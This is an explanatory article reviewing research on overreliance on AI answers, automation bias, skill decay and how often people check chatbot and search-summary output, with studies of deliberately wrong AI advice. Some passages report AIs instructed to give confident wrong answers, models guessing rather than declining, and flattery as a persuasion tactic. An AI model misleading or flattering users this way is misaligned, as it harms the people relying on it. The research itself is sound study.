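# Does reliance on instant AI answers erode critical thinking and checking habits, and what follows for security and decisions?

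## What would it mean for AI answers to erode critical thinking?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's wrong output when checking it or using one's own judgment would have given a better result. Psychologists and engineers have studied the same problem with machines since at least the early 1980s, in control rooms and cockpits, where a person watches a machine and has to step in when it fails. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now put people in much the same position in everyday life. They answer almost any question in seconds, in fluent prose, and often only the person who asked can check the answer. Critics fear that people who get used to this will lose some of their critical thinking, which here means judging whether a claim is supported before accepting it.

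Suppose a man gets a text message that seems to come from his bank. According to the text, a $900 payment is about to leave his account, and he can cancel it through a link. He pastes the message into a chatbot and asks whether it is real. The chatbot replies that it looks like a normal fraud alert, so he taps the link and enters his password. The message is fake. Verification means testing an answer against something other than the answer itself. In this case it would have taken two minutes, because he could have called the bank at the number on the back of his card.

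Someone who tells this story to show that AI erodes critical thinking could mean any of three things.

One meaning is that people accept wrong answers while they are using the AI. The man in the story did this, and a call to the bank would have caught the fake message, so his mistake was overreliance. But the story doesn't show how well he can spot fake messages on his own. He may be very good at it and have been in a hurry.

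Erosion could also mean that people do worse just after they lose access to the AI. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a text he has received. The next morning the chatbot is down, a second text arrives, and he judges it less well than he would have if he had never asked about the first. Testing for this effect requires taking the AI away from people who have used it and comparing them with similar people who never had it, as Liu, Christian, Dumbalska and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. The drop in performance might pass within an hour.

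The most serious claim is that repeated use changes people permanently. After a year of asking the chatbot, the man can no longer tell a real message from a fake, or no longer thinks to call the bank. Showing this requires a study that follows people over time and includes a comparison group without the AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a four-week news study, had no such group.

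Each of these can happen without the others. Someone whose skills are intact can still accept a wrong answer, and skills can decay for years without a visible mistake if the AI happens to be right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes part of this distinction, using "overreliance" for a failure of judgment in one instance and "overdependence" for the pattern that can build up with extended use.

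News coverage can blur the difference between thinking less critically while using AI and losing the ability to think critically. In Futurism, Al-Sibai (2025) reported on a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers under the headline *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*. The researchers had asked 319 workers to describe occasions when they used AI on the job and how much critical thinking they did each time. Workers who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically. These are workers' own accounts of their effort while using AI, so they cannot show that anyone has lost a skill.

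### Skill and habit

The word "skills" in that headline is also a problem, because being able to check an answer is different from actually checking it. In 1988 and 1989, at the request of the American Philosophical Association, a panel of 46 experts went through six rounds of questions to agree on what critical thinking is. *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) reports that the panel distinguished cognitive skills, such as analysis, evaluation and inference, from dispositions, such as inquisitiveness and diligence in seeking information. The panel added that people who have the skills but fail to use them properly hardly count as good critical thinkers. *Measuring Student Success Skills* (Evans, 2020), a literature review, also notes that a person may be able to judge whether information is true and still not do it.

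With the bank message, the skill is knowing that anyone can fake a sender's name, that the address behind the link matters, and that the number on the card is safe to call. The habit is using that knowledge unprompted, even on a busy morning. A person can lose one and keep the other. The man may keep the skill but drop the habit, because the chatbot has been right forty times in a row and each call to the bank would have wasted two minutes. Or he may keep the habit without the skill, and check the message by calling the number printed in it, which is also fake.

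The difference between skill and habit affects what a study can show. A test in which people judge whether twenty headlines are true measures their skill but not their habit of checking, because they have been told to judge. Someone could do well on it and never check anything at home. Records of how often people open an AI's sources show the habit, but not whether people could have judged the sources if they had looked.

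### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, as the man did when he tapped the link. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The man would have made this second kind of error if his phone had had a scam filter and he had assumed the message was safe because the filter didn't block it.

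The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. The trade magazine Aviation Today (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red, 100 times in all. Half of them had only the map and gauges, while the rest also had a computer aid that announced each event and how to respond.

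The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events and a wrong prompt on six others. The experimenters had warned the aided students beforehand that it was not perfect, and had told them that the map and gauges were always correct. These were on the same screen, so the students could check the aid at a glance.

On the six events without a prompt, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while the students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%). On the six events with a wrong prompt, the aided students followed the prompt an average of 3.92 times (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

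It is less well known that the aided students did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without the aid. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. At those rates, an aid that failed on roughly one event in five would leave people no better off than having no aid, although people would probably trust a worse aid less and behave differently. An aid can therefore cause automation bias and still improve overall performance, so a high rate of accepted errors does not by itself mean that people should stop using it.

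The experiment also shows that people can have the skill to check without the habit. The students without an aid caught 97% of the unprompted events, so students were well able to read the gauges. The aided students often didn't check them, even though they didn't think the machine was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

Professional pilots did something similar in a related study that Aviation Today describes. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a real fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

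Instructions did little to close that gap. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka told some that they must verify every prompt and showed others the word "Verify" next to the prompts. Neither step reduced errors of either kind, nor did adding a second crew member. Only teaching people explicitly about the two errors had an effect, reducing errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but leaving errors of omission unchanged.

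It is unclear how far this result carries over to chatbots. Students on the simulator had seconds to respond while handling a joystick, which should make them more likely to rely on the machine than someone reading a chatbot's answer. But checking a chatbot's answer usually takes far more effort than glancing at a gauge. The experiment does show that people will follow a machine against reliable evidence in front of them. It can't show whether this reliance does lasting damage, because Skitka never took the aid away from the students who had used it.

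### What happens to the skill when the machine does the work

The case for lasting damage starts with an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial plants and flight decks, and that people who worry about AI still repeat. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

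Operators need skill to take over from an automatic system, but their skills fade without practice. Manual skills lose their timing. Knowledge is easier to recall the more often a person recalls it, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may therefore now be inexperienced at running it. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the process needs unusual handling and the operator needs to be more skilled than average. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

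Monitoring a computer is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research finding that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear what the operator should check those decisions against.

Bainbridge noted a concern, especially relevant to AI, that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. Never acquiring a skill is different from deskilling, which means losing a skill one had, and a study of experienced adults will not detect the failure to acquire it. A forty-year-old who asks a chatbot about a bank message has twenty years of experience with junk mail, which a fifteen-year-old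 may lack.

Bainbridge did not measure how fast people's judgment decays, and her argument is strongest for jobs where a person must act within minutes. She ends the paper by conceding that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The man with the text message could put the phone down and think, though the sender tries to prevent this by claiming that a payment is about to leave his account. Testing would be needed to find out whether his judgment fades with disuse the way a plant operator's manual skills do.

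Someone who uses a chatbot to judge messages still needs to be able to judge them without it, even if the chatbot is always available and working normally. Constant access would make that skill unnecessary only if the chatbot were always right. Because it can be wrong, the user needs the skill, which is the only thing that could make them doubt a wrong reply.

### Measuring what use leaves behind

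Testing for lasting change requires deciding what to compare with what, and many discussions get this wrong. In the University of Bergen working paper *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) offers two measures for tools that help people judge whether claims are true.

The Epistemic Transfer Effect, or ETE, is about later. People practice judging claims, some with the AI and some in another way. After a delay, for example one or two weeks, everybody judges new claims without AI. The claims have to be new, or the test would only show what people remember of the old ones. Then:

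ETE = (later accuracy after practice with AI) − (later accuracy after the other kind of practice)

The "other kind" can be practice without AI, or no further practice at all. Trattner wants both comparisons, because they answer different questions.

Tool-Removal Cost, or TRC, is about now. After practicing with the AI, people judge some new claims with it and some without it, in an order set by chance:

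TRC = (accuracy now with the tool) − (accuracy now without the tool)

TRC measures how much the tool helps at the moment. Trattner stresses that, despite its name, it does not measure lost skill or dependence. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Four groups start out equally good at judging messages, the messages are equally hard each time, and each figure is the share judged correctly.

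| Group (all numbers invented) | At the start, no AI | After practice, with the AI | After practice, without the AI | Two weeks later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced with AI tool A | 60% | 90% | 65% | 65% |
| Practiced with AI tool B | 60% | 77% | 52% | 52% |
| Practiced without AI | 60% | – | 72% | 72% |
| Did not practice | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |

The drop in performance when a tool is taken away does not show whether its users have lost ability. Users of Tool A score 25 points lower without it, but they are still five points better on their own than when they began. The drop is large because the tool is very good. Users of Tool B also score 25 points lower without it, but they are eight points worse on their own than when they began.

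Compared with the people who practiced without AI, the users of tool A have an ETE of 65 − 72, or minus seven points. They improved, but by less than that group. Compared with the people who did not practice, their ETE is plus five. The seven-point gap can still matter a great deal, for instance in a school where the AI replaces the exercises, but it reflects missed learning rather than deskilling. Tool B is different because its users fell below both their own starting point and the people who did not practice.

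Two sets of claims are rarely equally hard, so a change from the starting score may reflect a difference in the claims more than a change in the people. And when researchers find no statistically significant difference between groups, the groups may still differ, because the study may have been too small to detect it. Trattner therefore asks researchers to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none. If a tool clearly helps while people are using it, and their later unaided scores match those of a comparison group within that margin, Trattner calls the result "verification on loan" relative to that group.

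A real study that Trattner uses as an example shows how hard the standard is to meet. The researchers randomly assigned 552 American adults to practice on ten health claims with an AI that gave its verdict first, an AI that showed evidence and asked for a judgment before giving its verdict, or sources and no AI. Straight after practice, people in the verdict-first group got 88.6% of claims right with the AI and 69.2% without it, while those in the evidence-first group got 92.1% and 64.3%. Trattner does not call these drops of about 19 and 28 points removal costs, because the claims with AI help always came before the claims without it, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the gap.

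About eight days later, 474 of the participants came back and judged sixteen new claims without the AI's answers. The results were too uncertain to show which of the two AI groups did better, or to rule out a difference between them. The study had no group without practice, and the claims at the start and end were not matched for difficulty, so it can't show whether ten rounds with an AI left people better or worse at checking than before. It also provides no evidence about overreliance, because the AI was always right.

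## How often do people check what an AI tells them?

Judging by logs of searches and chats, people rarely open the sources behind an AI's answer. These logs are the best records of ordinary use because they capture what people did. Surveys are weaker evidence because they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

### Logs of searches and chats

Since 2024, Google has put an AI-written summary at the top of many search pages, with links to some of its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing of 900 American adults who let Pew log the pages they visited in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

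The true figure may be somewhat higher than 1%, though even several times that would be low. Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary. It also reran the searches in April to see what each page contained, so some people may have originally seen a different summary or none.

Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking, because a person who doubts a summary may ignore its links and compare it with the ordinary results underneath, or run a second search. *SearchLog* (2026), which presents a tool for recording searches in laboratory studies, notes that people can now read and use information on the results page without clicking, so click logs miss part of what they do. And many summaries aren't worth checking. Someone who wants to know when a film came out loses little if the answer is off by a year.

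People also clicked on ordinary results less often when there was a summary, on 8% of visits against 15% without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without. The summaries may not be the cause of these differences, because they tended to appear for different kinds of search. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word and for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants the shop's website and will click through to it with or without a summary.

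Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the same data, adjusting for the length and phrasing of each search and for each person's tendency to click. People still clicked less when a summary appeared. The researchers don't claim that the summaries caused the difference, because the summaries weren't randomly assigned.

Newer click data show a similar pattern, but estimates of its size differ. The research company SparkToro studied US Google searches from January through April 2026. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* reports that clicks fell by nearly 60% when an AI summary appeared, and that 68% of all searches ended without a click. Dombrowski (2026), in *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior*, puts the share of searches without a click at nearly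 half. The gap suggests that these estimates depend heavily on whose searches a company can see and how it counts them.

Chat logs offer more direct evidence, because they include what people write back. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyzed 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. An AI model identified users checking facts in 8.7% of the conversations, questioning Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and pointing out missing context in 20.3%.

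All three were less common when Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code:

| What the user did | Claude produced a document, app or code | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |

Anthropic suggests that people may question work less when it looks finished. It also offers two less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less when someone is designing a web page, and people may test the product outside the chat. We can't rule out either one from the chat logs. A programmer who runs Claude's code checks it better than one who asks Claude whether it is sure, but only the question appears in the chat.

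The logs therefore don't include checks that people make outside the chat, which lowers the measured rates. But Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which probably raises them. The man with the bank message, for example, would have been left out because he asked only one question.

Users who refined their requests during a conversation questioned Claude's reasoning more often than those who did not (17.9% against 3.2%). Anthropic's advice to keep the conversation going may be sound, but this gap is weak evidence for it. Longer conversations give people more chances to object, and objecting is itself one way to refine an answer.

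### What people say about their own checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) is the survey behind the Futurism headline about lost critical thinking skills. Its 319 participants all used generative AI at work at least once a week, and each gave three real examples of doing so. They reported some critical thinking in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%).

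Lee and colleagues defined critical thinking broadly, so this figure is not a rate of verification. Workers also counted things like setting a goal, rewording a prompt or fixing the tone of an email. When they described in their own words what they had done, 114 of the 319 workers mentioned comparing the AI's claims with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI had cited. Others may have done the same without mentioning it.

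For each example, the workers also rated their confidence from one to five in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the result. Each extra point of confidence in the AI went with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. If a worker had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on one task, the chance would be about 43% on a similar task where they trusted the AI one point more. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in themselves, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the result.

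A worker's general trust in AI made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for these ratings. People seem to decide task by task, and their confidence in an AI can come from having checked it, which makes the result less alarming than it first sounds. A worker who has compared fifty AI summaries with the original documents and found no mistakes may reasonably trust the fifty-first without checking it. The survey can't distinguish this worker from one who never checked any of them, and Lee and colleagues say they have not established what causes what.

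The researchers also asked whether AI had changed how much effort different kinds of thinking required. For evaluating and checking quality, workers reported less effort in 55% of the examples and more effort in 16%. But workers who reported less effort may have done the same thinking with help, handed some of it to the AI, or simply thought less. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents also confused the effort of the whole task with the effort of thinking critically about it. One nurse in the survey had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients and then checked it against her hospital's guidelines. She could truthfully say that this took less effort than writing the pamphlet herself, even though she had verified it.

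Self-reports of effort can show where work feels easier, but not whether anyone would have caught a mistake, or even whether the output went unchecked. For example, one worker who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT saw no need to verify the text because another part of the team did that.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

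The 66% includes 24% who said they had done so only rarely, so someone who did it once last year would count. The other 42% said they did it sometimes or more often. On separate questions about good habits, such as verifying the accuracy of output before using it, about half the employees said they did these things most of the time or always. Both results can be true of the same person, since someone who usually checks can also remember times when they didn't.

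The survey's figure on mistakes is a closer measure of overreliance, because relying on an answer without evaluating it does no harm if the answer is right. Of these employees, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, including 25% who said it happened rarely. Some of these mistakes may have come from misreading a correct answer. But people dislike admitting carelessness even in an anonymous survey, and Gillespie and colleagues think the true rates may be higher. They also found, like Lee and colleagues, that employees who trusted AI more tended to engage with it less critically. The interviews began in November 2024, so respondents were describing their experience with models that are now two years old.

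### A questionnaire for spotting people who check

If some people habitually check what AI tells them, a questionnaire might identify them. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item scale for this in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. It covers whether people verify AI output, want to understand how AI works, and reflect on the consequences of using it.

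To see whether the scores predicted behavior, the researchers gave 191 adults twelve statements through a chatbot, half of them true and half false. Six came with a link to a page that showed whether the statement was true. The others had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. Participants marked each statement correct, incorrect or unsure, and afterwards said how many they had verified and how.

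People with higher scores reported verifying more, but the scores accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reported checking. They accounted for 6% of the variation in how many statements people judged correctly. The researchers did not log whether anyone opened a link or ran a search, so whether the scale predicts actual checking remains untested.

This gap matters more because higher scorers did clearly better on the statements without a useful link, but not detectably better on the statements with one. Lau and colleagues infer that the higher scorers looked for evidence elsewhere. But the higher scorers may just have known more about the topics, which the study did not measure. They may also have been more willing to commit to an answer. "Unsure" counted as wrong, so a person who guessed on every statement would get half of them right on average, while an equally ignorant person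 who always answered "unsure" would get none.

### How often the answers are wrong

The more often an AI is wrong, the more it matters that people don't check its answers. Error rates vary greatly with the question and the model.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. So someone who checks one answer and finds it correct can't assume that the next answer to nearly the same question will also be correct. These figures aren't an error rate for everyday use, because the researchers built the test from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, and nearly three quarters of the mistakes came from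 misreading images.

Models also differ in how often they give a wrong answer to a factual question instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this as a share of the questions a model could not answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

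The 59% is a share of the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, not of all its answers. Suppose one model knows the answers to 90 questions out of 100 and guesses wrong on six of the other ten. A second model knows only 40, guesses wrong on three of the other 60, and declines to answer the remaining 57. The first model guesses far more often when it doesn't know (60% of the time, against 5%), but most people would still find it more useful, even though they would have six wrong answers to catch instead of three.

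In 2025, at least, news was harder for AI than either of these tests might suggest. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade answers to common news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant problems in 45% of about 3,000 answers, according to a summary of the same title by DW, one of the broadcasters. That figure includes poor sourcing as well as false statements. The EBU counted major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%.

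Companies have since replaced the models behind those assistants, and the answers were already improving at the time. DW notes that more than half of the answers in a February 2025 BBC study had significant problems. The graders also worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for readers, which may have made them strict. Even so, major errors in a fifth of answers is a lot for questions that many people now ask a chatbot.

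Multiplying the share of wrong answers by the share that nobody checks would estimate how many errors go unnoticed only if people checked at random, which they probably don't. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 116 of the 319 workers said they thought critically to avoid a bad outcome, such as faulty code or, for one pharmacist, a suspension. Checking also finds fewer mistakes when errors are rare. If 2% of answers are wrong, a person has to check about fifty to find one mistake, compared with about five if 20% are wrong.

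### Whether people check less than they used to

Low rates of checking don't by themselves show a decline, because people may never have checked much. One hint is that, in the Pew Research Center data, people clicked on a result only 15% of the time even on pages without an AI summary. Before AI summaries, Google had for years placed short extracts from websites at the top of its results, and Chapekis and colleagues cite earlier research finding that such features could also reduce clicks. SparkToro has also reported a rise in searches without clicks for years, though Tech Newsday cautions that the company changed its data providers and methods during that time.

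There is even less comparison data for chatbots. Anthropic looked at a single week and describes its figures as a baseline for later studies. In a separate analysis of its logs, Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses, but a successful response doesn't show that the user checked it.

The little other evidence available does not suggest that checking has collapsed. Gillespie and colleagues compared data from 17 countries in 2022 and 2024 and found that employees' trust in AI at work had fallen slightly as more of them used it, perhaps because they had run into its mistakes. If less trust goes with more critical thinking, as both large surveys found, checking might even have increased. Lau and colleagues found that people who used AI more often scored higher on their scale. Those people may have learned from experience to be careful, or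 careful people may have been more comfortable using AI to begin with. To find out, someone would have to follow the same people from before they started using a chatbot and record how often they checked its answers.

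## Why do people accept a wrong answer from an AI?

Researchers can rarely tell from logs of ordinary use which unchecked answers were wrong. In experiments, they instead give people questions with known answers, arrange for the AI to get some or all of them wrong, and count how often people accept its wrong answers.

### Experiments with a wrong AI

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in which the AI was almost always wrong. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. Monica drives a Toyota, but their model, Step 3.5 Flash, gave a Fiat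 500, an Alfa Romeo and a 1960 Fiat 600 as answers at different times. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

In the first experiment, half the participants could choose to ask the live model each question. People without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with it. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers switched to recorded answers for the second experiment. This time people without the AI declined 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people with it.

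A wrong answer cost nothing in those two experiments. In the other three, half the participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". They were told this rule once, at the start, in the third experiment, and at every question in the fourth and fifth. The fifth also showed the AI's answer automatically instead of waiting for people to ask.

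| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in these three experiments, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them gave up answers they knew or could have guessed. The 9.2% may be too high, because one of the AI's recorded answers, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, is on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Anyone who copied it would have scored a point.

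Only the third experiment measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, unpaid participants' confidence averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. The 29.6 includes ratings for questions that people had declined to answer, but this explains little of the gap. Even if they had rated all of those at zero, their average for the rest would be only about 36.

Payment helped somewhat. Paid participants asked for the AI's answer less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the third experiment and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth. They also got more answers right. But they said "I don't know" far less often than people without the AI, which cost them money. At the fourth experiment's rates, the average paid participant with the AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions and the average one without it about three cents, while someone who always answered "I don't know" would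 lose nothing.

Few people can work out what Monica drives by thinking about it, but people can solve the puzzles in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) that way. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people to study "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Each of their seven puzzles had a tempting wrong answer and a right one that took some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

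Participants with the AI could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, these participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they gave the AI's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

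The 79.8% overstates the AI's influence, because the wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves. People without the AI solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. The change in accuracy is a better guide:

- With no AI, people got 45.8% right.
- With an AI set to give the right answer, they got 71.0% right.
- With an AI set to give the wrong answer, they got 31.5% right.

When the AI was wrong, access to it therefore lowered people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. That average includes puzzles on which they never opened the chat. If the whole drop came from puzzles on which they did open it, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. People with the AI were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77.0 against 65.3 out of 100), even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

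In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but had no detectable effect on how selectively they followed the AI. In the third, half of the 450 participants were offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other half. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so general distrust of the AI doesn't explain the difference.

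Even so, pay and feedback did not clearly make people less vulnerable to a wrong AI. With pay and feedback, the share of correct answers rose from 30.7% to 45.5% when the AI was wrong, but it also rose from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one puzzle each participant solved without the AI. The gap between the two grew from about 12 percentage points to about 19.

Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the final answer. Someone who reads the AI's explanation carefully and finds it convincing counts the same as someone who copies the answer without reading the explanation.

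An early experiment with ChatGPT showed that people don't believe everything an AI tells them. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment, in which 2,159 Americans looked at 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline. The researchers measured discernment, the ability to tell true items from false ones, as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed.

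ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. It did badly on the 20 true ones, labelling three as true, four as false and 13 as unsure. People who saw its fact-checks were 4.5 points worse at telling true headlines from false ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The clear harm was that belief in the four true headlines labelled false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines labelled unsure rose by about nine points. The 18 correct verdicts on false headlines had no detectable effect on belief.

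So people accepted some of ChatGPT's mistakes and gained little from its correct answers. Fact-checks written by humans raised discernment by 18 points, but those were always correct, and the researchers collected that group's answers a year later. The study is now mainly of historical interest because ChatGPT 3.5 answered without searching the web, so its answers about recent news were guesses.

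### What might cause it

Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that people accept wrong AI answers partly because the answers are fluent. A smooth, definite answer may make a question feel settled, so people don't stop to ask whether they know enough to answer it. Their experiments can't confirm this because all of the AI's answers were fluent, with no less fluent ones for comparison. They also suggest that people may trust the AI, or that having an answer at hand may make people feel they have less to lose by committing to one.

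Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, come closer to a test. They had an AI argue for right or wrong answers to questions about physics, probability and logic, in chats of up to five minutes. In one of their four experiments, these chats were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of which option the AI considered correct. This shows that people respond to more than the answer itself, but it doesn't isolate the effect of smooth prose, because a chat also adds reasons and replies. It can also add flattery, the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

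Another suggestion is that people adopt the AI's confidence and come to feel that its knowledge is their own. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, who found that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. The jump in confidence from 30 to 76 fits this idea, but it has a simpler explanation. Participants rated their confidence in the answer, not in themselves. Someone who copies an answer from a source they expect to be right three times in four should rate their confidence in it at about 75.

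This higher confidence is a poor guide to when to check, whatever its cause. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and on average they were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Someone who checked only when unsure would not have checked the wrong answers much more often than the right ones.

People may also accept wrong answers because checking takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone.

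People accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones, where they could quickly trace the path themselves. On the hardest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's path was drawn on the maze, which let them see whether it went through a wall. Writing out the same path as a list of steps ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following the list was nearly as much work as solving the maze. When the part of the path beyond the wall was shown in blue to a group of 15 people, none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

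People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. These results are evidence that people can resist a machine's suggestions. But a wrong path through a maze is easy to see once someone looks, whereas a person can check a chatbot's answer about a drug or a contract carefully and still miss a mistake.

People who do check an AI's answers may also miss errors because errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It concludes that verifying an AI's output can take more resources as the AI gets more accurate. This resembles the vigilance problem Bainbridge described in control rooms.

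None of the experiments above could detect this effect, because their AIs made so many mistakes. The AI was wrong almost every time about the films, about half the time on the puzzles, and one time in five on the mazes. A person who uses a good model for work may get one wrong answer in a hundred, and may be less likely to notice it than a participant who has just seen three errors.

### When a check is worth making

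The idea that people weigh costs and benefits can be turned into a rule. Checking an answer pays when

error rate × chance that the check catches the error × loss if the error gets through > cost of checking

Suppose an AI gets 5% of answers wrong, a check catches 80% of those errors, and an error that gets through takes 100 minutes to fix. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.80 × 100 = 4 minutes on average, so a two-minute check is worth making. If the AI gets only 1% of answers wrong, the same check saves 0.8 minutes on average and is no longer worth making. It breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%.

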